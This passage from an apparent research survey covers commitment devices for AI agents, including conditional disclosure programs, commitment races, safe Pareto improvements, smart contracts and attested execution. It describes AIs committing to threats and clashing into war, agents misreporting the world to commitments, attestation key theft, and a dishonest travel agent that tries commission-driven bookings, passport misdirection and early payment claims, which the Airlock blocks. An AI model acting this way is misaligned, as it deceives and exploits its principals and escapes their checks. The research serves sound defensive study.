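Conditional disclosure also avoids the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit, which applies when a buyer and a seller cannot prove what an object is worth to them. Suppose both traders submit devices that disclose their true values and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value is higher. If the seller's value is 30 and the buyer's is 60, they trade at 45 and each gains 15. This plan is efficient, needs no subsidy, and never leaves either trader worse off for taking part.

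This rule is not incentive compatible, since a buyer that could pretend its value was 40 would pay only 35. But the device discloses the buyer's actual value, so the buyer cannot lie about it. When each trader's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the traders share the full average gain of 16.67, compared with about 14 under the best rule without proof.

The disclosure has to be conditional here too. If the buyer proved its value of 60 while the seller could still set the price, the seller could charge 60.

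Agents may also withhold private information when disclosure is free and they have no weak point to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from work by Dan Kovenock, Florian Morath and Johannes Münster, in which two firms bid for a prize and both must pay their bids. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the firms may disclose their values before bidding. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each bids half the square of that value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the firms bid 0.32 and 0.18, so the winner gains 0.48 and the loser loses 0.18.

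With conditional devices, both firms could disclose their values. The firm with the higher value would then bid 0.01 and gain 0.79, while the other would bid nothing. This arrangement would fail if the firms couldn't prove their values, because the firm with a value of 0.6 would claim a higher one.

### Programs that decide whether to disclose

The devices in the theorem, like Tennenholtz's program, recognise only exact matches. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program based on Oesterheld's, which has a small probability *e* of cooperating without checking and otherwise simulates its partner.

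Simulation is harder to stop when programs have private information. A program may need to know its partner's type to cooperate without checking, so the partner must also disclose its type without checking. The programs coordinate this with shared random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each level of simulation. A program can read the numbers for its own level and the next.

For two agents, the routine that decides whether to disclose works roughly as follows:

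- If the number for the current level is below *e*, disclose.
- Otherwise, simulate the other program. Disclose only if it discloses and carries out its part of the deal or of the agreed punishment.

A separate routine decides how to act:

- If the number for the next level is at least *e*, check whether the other program discloses. If it does not, punish it. If it does, cooperate outright when the number for the current level is below *e*. Otherwise, simulate the other program's action and cooperate only if it cooperates.
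- If the number for the next level is below *e*, run a shortened version of the other program's disclosure routine, which stops as soon as it tries to call another program. Cooperate if this version discloses, and otherwise punish.

The simulations end when two successive numbers are below *e*, which is certain to happen eventually. At that point, two copies of the program disclose and cooperate without simulating further. The copies one level up respond by doing the same, and so on up to the real game, so two copies always carry out the deal.

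The programs never learn which level they are on, so they cannot cooperate only in simulations.

An agent that submits a different program may meet with cooperation that it hasn't earned. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that it can gain at most (1 − *e*)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the highest payoff available to anyone in the game. Choosing *e* involves the same trade-off as in Oesterheld's program:

| *e* | Most a cheat can gain, as a share of the highest payoff | Average draws until two successive numbers are below *e* |
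|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 110 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | about 1 million |

The work can grow much faster than the number of levels, because each simulation may start several others. To run the program in practice, users would need a way to reuse results.

The program also sometimes discloses its owner's type to a cheat, and the owner cannot take that information back. The limit on the cheat's gain covers only payoffs within the game, so it understates the danger if the information is also valuable elsewhere.

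### What the devices require

All these results assume that no agent can fake a disclosure. Suppose a weak B could fake a display of military strength, and A would detect the fake with probability *q* and, if it did, offer nothing. B would expect 0.6 − 0.4*q* from faking and 0.3 from honesty, so A would have to detect at least three fakes in four to remove B's incentive to fake. Inspectors may be able to detect that many when they count tanks, but a buyer's value for an object is harder to verify because it may depend on plans that only its principal knows.

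The devices must also be readable, but a program's code may contain the secret it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information, so that the agent can show only the strategy. They also suggest that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full and report only what the devices agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. They add that developers may have to coordinate to make neural networks' commitments readable.

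The owner of a device must also be unable to override it, because A would gain 0.1 by attacking once its inspectors had found the weak point.

A punishment must work even though the punishers don't know the deviator's type. Suppose B can earn 1 in only one of two markets, and only B knows which. A can close one market, and if it knew which one B could use, it could keep B from earning anything. Because A must guess, the payoffs for B's two types under any punishment add up to at least 1, so a deal that gave each type 0.3 would be unenforceable. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* covers games with a property called "uniform punishment strategies", including games where players contribute to a public good.

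The punishers must also hide their own private information from the deviator, which might otherwise use it to reduce the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that the devices of Peters and Szentes disclose private information unconditionally, so they can sustain fewer deals.

Finally, the agents need to choose the same deal. In the war example, A prefers terms that give B little more than B expects from war, while B prefers a share equal to its full chance of winning. If each submits a device for the terms it prefers, each device treats the other as a breach, and the agents may fight even though both could have proved their private information.

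### Showing information and then forgetting it

B would also be safe if A's inspectors could measure B's army and then forget where its weak point was. Schlegel and Sun model this with an imaginary pill, X. A player that takes X can no longer distinguish between certain past events, and cannot recover what it has forgotten. It remembers that it took the pill, and the other players see it do so. It can choose what to forget even before learning it.

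Forgetting could solve a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in markets for information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. Suppose a seller's data are equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing to a buyer. Without an inspection, the buyer will pay at most 50. If the seller could get 60 elsewhere for good data, it will offer this buyer only worthless data, and the market collapses.

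In Schlegel and Sun's solution, the buyer pays the price into escrow and then inspects the information. If the buyer likes the information, the seller gets the money. If not, the buyer gets its money back only after taking X. The seller can also take X, so that it cannot sell the same information to somebody else.

One proposal for resolving wars is that each country's general inspects the other's base, negotiates a settlement and then forgets the details. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, country A remembers the other country's weak point and must keep its promise not to attack it. If A's general forgets the weak point, A needs no such promise, as long as the general cannot act on the information or pass it on first.

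Forgetting can also replace a commitment about prices. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 30 and then raises the price to 60 for a customer that bought. Customers foresee this, so those that would pay between 30 and 60 wait until the second day, when the price is still 30 for them. The shop earns 45 on average over the two days. If it forgets who bought, it charges 50 on both days and earns 50. But the customer's average benefit falls from 32.5 to 25, which is more than the shop gains.

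An agent can even use forgetting to win a standoff. In another example, a buyer offers $4,000 for a carpet priced at $10,000, and each side waits for the other to give in. The buyer takes X, a pill that makes it keep forgetting how long it has been waiting, while the seller has no such pill. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct, the buyer never raises its offer and the seller gives in.

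## When the power to commit makes everyone worse off

The carpet buyer wins its standoff because only the buyer can take the pill. If both sides could bind themselves to hold out, neither might ever give in. Game theorists study such standoffs with the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each agent can yield or hold firm:

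| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A holds firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best choice here depends on what the other does, unlike in the dilemma. A wants to hold firm if B will yield, and to yield if B will hold firm. In two equilibria, one agent yields and the other holds firm, and each agent prefers the one in which the other yields. If A can visibly bind itself to hold firm before B chooses, B will yield to get 1 instead of 0, and A will get 4.

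If neither agent can commit or see the other's choice, there is also an equilibrium in which each holds firm half the time. Holding firm then brings 4 or 0 with equal probability, and yielding brings 3 or 1, so both choices average 2. One time in four, both agents hold firm and get 0.

If both agents can commit, each decides whether to bind itself immediately to hold firm or to wait and see what the other has done. If both wait, they play as before and expect 2 each. In the only equilibrium of the commitment stage where both behave alike, each binds itself with probability 2/3. Committing then brings an expected 4 × 1/3, or 1.33, and waiting brings 1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, also 1.33.

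| | Chance of disaster | Average payoffs: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither can commit** | 25% | 2, 2 |
| **Only A can commit** | 0% | 4, 1 |
| **Both can commit** | 47% | 1.33, 1.33 |

### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap on a much larger scale. The argument has five steps:

1. Some agents choose actions only by their expected consequences, and ignore how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat itself, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.
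2. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.
3. Being first depends on what agents know, not on the clock. An agent that keeps studying the others may learn of their commitments before it has made its own, and will then adapt to them.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought the matter through, although all would benefit if everyone waited.
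5. Agents that commit in ignorance of one another may make commitments that clash.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. This is the product rule that Zlotkin and Rosenschein used to divide deliveries. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When the AIs meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

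Two reasonable standards can clash. Suppose A and B have 10 units to share, but B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is 6.67 for A and 3.33 for B. If A has bound itself to the second standard and B to the first, their demands total 11.67 units, more than the 10 available.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by altering its code, that others might find that commitment easier to believe, and that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against or have little reputation to lose. Another objection is that a clever agent would see the disaster coming. He replies that agents are under pressure to commit early, before they have become clever enough to foresee it. He does not claim that disaster is likely,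 and says he is not certain the problem is big.

The argument is strongest when an agent can bind itself faster than others can find out. A commitment cannot influence anyone who hasn't seen it, so an agent gains by rushing only if it expects the others to check for existing commitments before making their own. If they are rushing too, its commitment gains it nothing and risks a clash.

### Ways out of the race, and where they fail

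The conditional programs of the earlier sections let an agent respond to the other's commitment instead of guessing at it, but such programs can still clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how, using an example in which two principals, A and B, have AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0.

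Suppose A thinks B may have submitted a program that chooses slot 2 but gives way if A's program is "always slot 1". A can get 3 from this program only by submitting "always slot 1". Any other program gets A at most 1, so A does best with "always slot 1" if the chance that B's program gives way is above one third. If B reasons the same way about A, both submit programs that never give way, and they miss the meeting. Each program could have read the other, but the principals chose them based on mistaken beliefs about each other's programs.

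An agent could instead refuse to reward commitments made to exploit it. If B never yields to an agent that has bound itself to hold firm, A gets 0 by binding itself and has no reason to do it. B could also yield some of the time, but not often enough for A to gain by committing. For example, B could always yield when A stays uncommitted and yields, but yield only 74 per cent of the time when A has bound itself to hold firm. A would then get 3 by yielding and 2.96 on average by committing.

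This works if A knows B's policy before it commits. If A committed earlier, or wrongly expected B to give in, the strict version of the policy leads to disaster every time and the milder version does so about one time in four. B must also be able to recognise exploitation. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs go to war because each follows such a policy but they have different standards for what counts as exploitation.

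Revisable commitments have a different weakness. If A would drop its commitment on discovering that B had also bound itself, B can win by making a commitment it cannot revise. An outside authority could require a delay during which either agent may withdraw. But if both have announced that they will hold firm, each would like the other to withdraw, so they are playing Chicken again.

Another proposal is that an agent avoid predicting or simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. The other's plans then cannot influence it, but it also cannot use them to avoid a clash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) relied on this idea. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating.

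### Threats use the same machinery

A device that carries out promises can also carry out threats. Suppose A can destroy data worth 5 to B, at a loss of 1 to itself, and demands 4 to leave the data alone. Without such a device, A would rather do nothing if B refuses, so B has no reason to pay.

A can change this by depositing 2 with a third party, which keeps the money if B refuses to pay and A does not destroy the data. If B refuses, A would lose 1 by destroying the data but 2 by leaving it intact. The threat is now credible, and B does better by paying 4 than by losing 5. A program that B can read and A cannot change would have the same effect. The deposit holder or the computer running the program only has to follow its instructions, whether they help or harm B.

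B can protect itself if, before A commits, it visibly binds itself never to pay. If each binds itself without knowing about the other's commitment, A destroys the data, which leaves A with −1 and B with −5. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, likewise argues that if agents can verify one another's decision procedures, aggressive commitments become more credible and so more attractive, though so do cooperative ones.

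### Good outcomes that nobody chooses

In Chicken, each agent can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 by yielding. The commitment folk theorem therefore implies that suitable commitment devices can sustain any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each agent at least 1. These pairs include 3 for each agent, but also 4 for one and 1 for the other, so the agents still have to choose among them.

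Two agents may fail to agree even on an outcome that looks fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that an agent judges a proposed deal by what it expects to happen without one. If A and B are each 90 per cent sure that the other will yield, each expects 3.6 from holding firm and turns down a deal that gives each of them 3. No deal could satisfy both, because they would need at least 7.2 in total and can get at most 6. An agent without this confidence has a reason to fake it, because doing so may get it a better offer.

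### Binding oneself without a joint agreement

Agents may also lack the power to make their commitments depend on each other. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies two players who each choose an action, such as a tax rate, from a continuous range. Before choosing, each may commit to a narrower range. They commit simultaneously, cannot break their commitments, and cannot sign a joint contract.

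Suppose, for example, that A and B choose efforts *x* and *y* between 0 and 10. A's payoff is

3*x* + *y* + *xy*/4 − *x*²/2,

and B's is the same with *x* and *y* exchanged. A's best reply to *y* is 3 + *y*/4. Without commitments, both choose 4 and get 12, though they would get 16 each if both chose 8.

But if both bound themselves to 8, B would do better to bind itself to 5 instead, which would give it 20.5. The best they can achieve is for one player to bind itself to about 4.57 while the other stays free and responds with about 4.14, which gives the first player 12.14 and the second 13.15.

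| | A's effort | B's effort | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No commitment** | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| **A binds itself** | 4.57 | 4.14 | 12.14 | 13.15 |
| **Best joint plan** | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

Bade and colleagues prove that outcomes of this game of restrictions are generically inefficient when payoffs are smooth and neither action is at the end of its original range. "Generically" means that almost any slight change in the payoffs would eliminate an exception.

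This is because at least one player must end up at its best reply to the other's action. If neither did, one of them could gain by moving its restriction slightly towards its own best reply while the other stayed put. A player's payoff varies smoothly and peaks at its best reply, so a small change in its action from there barely lowers its own payoff but usually helps the other player. If the other made a small change in return, both could gain, but separate restrictions cannot enforce such an agreement. Bade and colleagues also show that the players achieve nothing more by tightening their restrictions over several rounds.

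Restrictions can still help, as they do in the example. In many games, restrictions help both players only if letting one player move first would also help both. Bade and colleagues construct an exception in which one player's best reply rises and then falls as the other player's action increases. They apply their results to tax treaties, which can help two countries competing for capital escape part of a race to the bottom.

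The theorem does not cover Chicken, where each agent chooses between two actions, possibly at random. But Chicken has a similar gap between what separate commitments achieve and what a joint commitment could achieve. Two agents can sustain a payoff of 3 each if both use a program that yields only to an exact copy of itself, whereas an agent that binds itself to yield unconditionally gets 1.

### Improving every outcome at once

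Agents may disagree about what would happen without a deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore look for deals that do not depend on the answer. They consider principals who delegate a game to representatives and cannot predict how the representatives will play it. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions so that every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the original ones.

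In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. The version here uses the payoffs of Chicken instead of theirs. Each country sends a representative, with or without an army, who can hold firm or yield. If both have armies, the payoffs are those in the table at the start of this section. If neither has one, the payoffs are the same except that when both hold firm, there is no war and each country gets 3. If only one has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −1.

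A representative left to choose freely will always bring an army, because that is better whatever the other side does. The two then play Chicken and may go to war. Instead, the countries can give these instructions:

- Leave the army at home.
- Treat an outcome in which both hold firm as if it were worth 0 to each country.
- Follow these instructions only if the other country has given the same ones. Otherwise, bring the army and hold firm.

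The representatives now face a game with the same payoffs, as they see them, as the one they would have played with armies. They should therefore hold firm or yield just as they would have then. But when both hold firm, each country gets 3 instead of 0. The other outcomes are unchanged.

| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Both yield** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
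| **A holds firm, B yields** | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **A yields, B holds firm** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **Both hold firm** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If each representative holds firm half the time, the average payoff rises from 2 to 2.75. Neither country needs to know this probability, and a country that is certain of winning the standoff loses nothing by agreeing.

The argument assumes that the representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such actions does not affect what they do. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names can matter, since people often use them to coordinate. The representatives must also be unable to make further commitments of their own.

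The second assumption is more likely to fail in practice. If B's representative knows that a clash no longer hurts its country, it may become bolder. If A's representative then yields every time, A would get 1, when it could have expected 2 with the armies present. The new instructions are therefore safe only if the representatives care about the payoffs in their instructions, for example because their principals pay them accordingly.

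Sometimes one principal can make an improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots each choose one of two projects and share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal the resource, so robot 2 controls access tightly, which slows both robots down. Robot 1's principal can forbid it to steal and tell it to value each pair of projects as it would if it were stealing. Robot 2 then gives it free access, and the choice between projects has the same structure as before.

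| Projects of robots 1 and 2 | Theft and tight control | No theft and free access |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 1** | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **1 and 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **2 and 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **2 and 2** | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

A related idea, called a "surrogate goal", can make extortion less harmful. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. In the data example, B could make its agent care about a worthless file as much as the real data. If A would lose only 0.5 by deleting the file, instead of 1 by deleting the data, A would rather threaten the file. When B's agent pays, the result is the same as before. When it refuses, A loses 0.5 and B's principal loses nothing. But B's agent must be just as willing to pay for the file as for the data, or A will go back to threatening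 the data.

### Selling the risk of a clash

Plain Chicken has no harmless version of the clash, so the agents need another way to improve the outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have them play a token game, in which each agent writes down a move that has no effect in itself. The agents commit in advance to the real moves and payments they will make after each possible pair of written moves.

Payments between the agents are not enough in the running example. When both yield, each gets 3. Their total of 6 is the highest available, so any change to that outcome would hurt one of them, and both payoffs must stay fixed. But 3 lies between an agent's best and worst payoffs, so if the new game is to keep the old one's structure, raising the payoffs below 3 would mean lowering the payoff of 4.

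The agents can get around this with the help of an outsider. They commit to yielding in the real game whatever they write, which always produces 6. They then pay each other so that each gets what the written moves would have brought in Chicken, and give the rest to whoever holds a security that they have sold beforehand:

| Written moves | A gets | B gets | The holder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both yield** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
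| **A holds firm, B yields** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **A yields, B holds firm** | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Both hold firm** | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the buyer expects each agent to write "hold firm" half the time, the security is worth 2 on average. The agents can sell it for up to 2 and split the money. If they get the full 2, each agent's average rises from 2 to 3. Any positive price makes both agents better off regardless of what they write, though the buyer may lose money.

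The agents must not make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to clash. The buyer must have no influence on how they play. The price must also stay hidden until they have played, because it could reveal what the buyer expects them to do.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Token games with payments made safe improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did, and with larger gains, but payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), they had examined commitments that others can check after the game, and found that deciding whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

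### Agreeing on the improvement

When several safe improvements are available, each agent may insist on the one it likes best. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful, each proposes a better outcome. If their proposals match, they carry out that outcome; otherwise they keep to their original plans. In the meeting example, two assistants that insist on different slots could both propose slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

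DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that principals always prefer to submit some program of this kind if they are sure nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate and they choose renegotiation when it doesn't affect their expected payoff. Under similar assumptions, each principal can count on at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In Chicken, that payoff is 1, the same as from giving in completely. They also show that this method cannot guarantee more in general.

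The comparison takes the original plans as given, but agents that expect renegotiation may choose more aggressive plans. If renegotiation raised the payoff from a clash in Chicken from 0 to 1, an agent would have nothing to lose by holding firm. Both would do so and get 1 each, less than the average of 2 they could expect without renegotiation. An agent therefore has good reason to renegotiate only if the other will not raise its demands in response.

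Timing also matters, because an agent that has irrevocably committed to a demand backed by a harmful threat can no longer replace it with a harmless one. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes plans to test whether AI models reason or act in ways incompatible with safe Pareto improvements.

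## Software and hardware that carry out commitments

A program can bind an agent only if the agent runs the same program that its partner has read. Suppose agent B's principal shows agent A a copy of FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate. The principal could run a program that always defects instead. The principal could also run FairBot until A has finished checking and replace it just before the deal, or keep FairBot running and cheat A through another agent that the promise does not cover.

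Engineers can partly close this gap by handing the promise to an executor that B's principal does not control. The executor might be a network of computers, a processor with a protected area of memory, or a program that checks each action before allowing it. This means A has to trust whoever builds and runs the executor instead of B's principal.

### Smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. They collect signed requests, called transactions, into blocks, and follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the blocks. A smart contract is a program on this ledger that can hold money and pay it out.

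A and B could use a smart contract to enforce the agreement under which an agent that defects alone pays the other 1.5. Each agent signs a transaction that moves 1.5 into the contract. The computers on the network check the signatures, run the contract's code and reject any payment that the code does not allow. Neither agent can then withdraw its deposit early or refuse to pay. They still have to trust that the code contains no mistakes and that enough of the network follows the procedure.

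If A and B are exchanging two digital currencies on the same blockchain, the contract can carry out both transfers or neither, so neither agent can cheat. But the contract cannot verify on its own whether A has delivered a shipment. For such facts, it needs reports from an outside service, called an oracle.

The oracle's operator then decides who gets the deposits. If B defects alone, it should lose 1.5, so it would pay the operator up to 1.5 for a false report that it cooperated. It would pay up to 3 for a report that A was the lone defector, because it would then collect A's deposit and keep its own. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that AI agents may feed a commitment inputs that misrepresent the world, even when nobody can break the commitment.

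Running a neural network inside a smart contract would be very expensive, because many computers would have to repeat the calculation. An agent can instead run the network elsewhere and supply a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs made networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Most real systems therefore relied on monitoring, with penalties for anyone caught cheating. That approach fails when cheating occasionally earns far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss from such a case.

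### Profiting from the order of transactions

The computers that run smart contracts belong to people with their own interests. Whoever produces the next block can usually see the pending transactions, and chooses which to include and in what order. The survey *SoK* (2026) identifies this discretion as the source of "maximal extractable value", the profit available from choosing, ordering and inserting transactions.

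Suppose an asset costs 100, and A signs a transaction to buy it for up to 110. In a practice called front-running, the block producer can buy the asset first and sell it to A for 110. The blockchain carries out A's transaction exactly as A signed it, but A pays 10 more than necessary. A could lower its limit to 102, but its purchase would then fail if the price rose to 103 for ordinary reasons.

Sun and colleagues describe the same problem in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60. An auctioneer that sees both bids can add a false bid of 99 and collect 99.

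Space in a block is limited, so a producer that inserts its own transaction gives up the fees from any it displaces. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) models a producer that does this whenever the profit exceeds the lost fees. If a block holds three transactions and the three best offers pay fees of 30, 20 and 15, the producer replaces the one paying 15 with its own whenever the manipulation earns more than 15.

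The producer can also use this power to capture the benefit of committing first. Suppose A and B play Chicken, and a smart contract accepts only the first commitment to hold firm that reaches it. The other agent then yields, so they never clash. The first agent gets 4 and the other gets 1, and each would therefore pay up to 3 to be first. If the producer sells first place to the higher bidder, competition pushes the price to about 3, and both agents end up with about 1, less than the 2 each could have expected if neither could commit.

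A producer can also leave a transaction out. If A must report B's breach before a deadline, B can pay producers to leave out the report until the deadline has passed. A longer deadline makes this more expensive if B has to pay off many producers. But on Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for smart contracts, specialised builders now assemble blocks, and *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) reports that two of them dominated the market by August 2024.

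Even a finished transaction may not be safe, because block producers may gain by rewriting the ledger if an old block contains an opportunity worth more than the normal reward for producing a block. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reviews this danger and several defences. Some hide transactions until their order is fixed, while others auction the right to choose the order or return part of the profit to users. Hiding transactions reduces the producer's discretion, but it adds delay and requires further cryptographic assumptions.

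In the auction, for example, each bidder could combine its bid with a random number and first publish only a hash of the two. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from data, but nobody can feasibly use it to recover the data or find other data that produce the same code. The auctioneer would then have to enter any false bid before seeing the real ones. The bidders would also need to leave deposits, because otherwise the auctioneer could enter several false bids and reveal only the most profitable one.

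### Secure processors and remote attestation

A secure processor is another way to run a program that its owner cannot secretly alter. It sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system should not be able to read or change. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use such areas to protect cryptographic keys and that cloud providers sell access to them as "confidential computing".

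Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is in the protected area. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads. For an AI agent, the hash can also cover the neural network's weights.
2. A sends a fresh random number, so that B's principal cannot answer with an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the random number and a public key that the program has just created.
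4. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and compares the hash with that of the program it has read.
5. The program signs its later messages with the matching private key, which never leaves the protected area.

B's principal can still replace FairBot with another program, but A will notice because the new program has a different hash and lacks the old private key. A may also delegate the checking. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a standard framework in which an attester supplies the evidence, a separate verifier checks it, and a relying party acts on the result. In some systems covered by *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), agents include an attested identity in their messages so that others can check the sender before working with it.

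Confidential computing takes far less computing time than a cryptographic proof. Schlegel and Sun, whose scheme for credible forgetting uses it, say it slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent.

A hash is not much use to A if B's code is secret. A cryptographic proof that a secret program is safe would not be enough either, because B might be running a different program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution in which an auditor inspects the code and publishes its findings with the code's hash. A can then use attestation to confirm that B is running the audited program without seeing the code, but A still has to trust the auditor's judgement.

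Attestation also does not force B's principal to keep the machine running. If the program has promised to deliver data on Friday, the principal can switch it off on Thursday. A promise to act therefore needs another safeguard, such as a deposit that goes to A if the data do not arrive. Similarly, a program that holds the only key to an account can limit spending from that account, but it cannot stop the principal from spending money held elsewhere.

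This arrangement is secure only if the processor's secrets stay hidden. Attackers have extracted information from protected areas by observing side effects such as the timing of memory access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that require physical access to the machine and exploit a weakness that manufacturers can fix only by changing the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a secret on which attestation depends from one generation of AMD server processors.

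With a stolen signing key, B's principal could produce a valid report for a program that is not running. Stealing the key may be expensive, but the principal can reuse it. If extracting the key costs 500 and each forged report gains the principal 1, the principal recovers that cost after 500 deals, or after a single deal that gains 500. The danger is greatest when the principal owns the machine. A could insist that the program run in a guarded data centre, where physical attacks should be harder according to *TEE Anchor*, but A would then have to trust the data centre's operator.

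*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, because knowing which program is running does not establish whether its actions are acceptable.

### A proof before every action

A designer can go further and have software check each action before it happens. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent must supply a mathematical proof that an action will respect its contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

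In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from an AI model whose instructions both sides fix when they sign. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate deposit of 300 euros for the agency. It pays the agency once the agent proves that it has confirmed bookings for all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the deposit back.

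The agent runs inside the Airlock and can act only through a fixed set of tools. Each tool comes with a model of what might happen while it is in use. Let D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) mean that using the tool with input *i* in situation *s* could lead to situation *s′*, during or after the call. Let C(*s′*) mean that *s′* respects every clause. The agent must prove that

D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) implies C(*s′*)

for every *s′* and for every permitted situation *s* that fits what the agent can see. It must also prove that the model covers the call, because otherwise there would be no *s′* to check and the condition would hold trivially.

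The family does not have to set a limit for each room. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants a room that will cost at most 700, including fees. Its total cannot exceed 1,600 euros, so it can prove that the booking respects the budget. If it then asks for a room costing up to 450, the total could reach 2,050, and no valid proof exists.

Ciliberto and colleagues follow a less than honest agent through the contract:

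| The agent's request | What the Airlock does |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejects it, because the hotel has no qualifying rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | Records a rating of 5 |
| Rate it again | Returns the recorded 5 |
| Book Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros | Makes the booking |
| Send the passport to an address in a fraudulent email | Rejects it, because the address is not the consulate's |
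| Claim the 300 euros while the visa is pending | Rejects it, because the job is unfinished |
| Claim the 300 euros with the trip booked and the visa granted | Pays the agency without asking the family |

The Airlock only checks proofs, so it does not need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or recognise the fraudulent email. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The agent has to find the proof, and if it fails, the action doesn't take place.

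Circumstances may change while the agent prepares its proof, so the Airlock runs a control program between the agent's actions. This program takes fresh readings and can end the contract before the deadline. The agent's proof must allow for a stated number of these control steps.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the protections the parties specified hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The agency gets paid only if the job was complete when payment began, and either payment or termination must begin by the deadline. Ciliberto and colleagues do not prove that the agent will finish the job or find its proofs in time.

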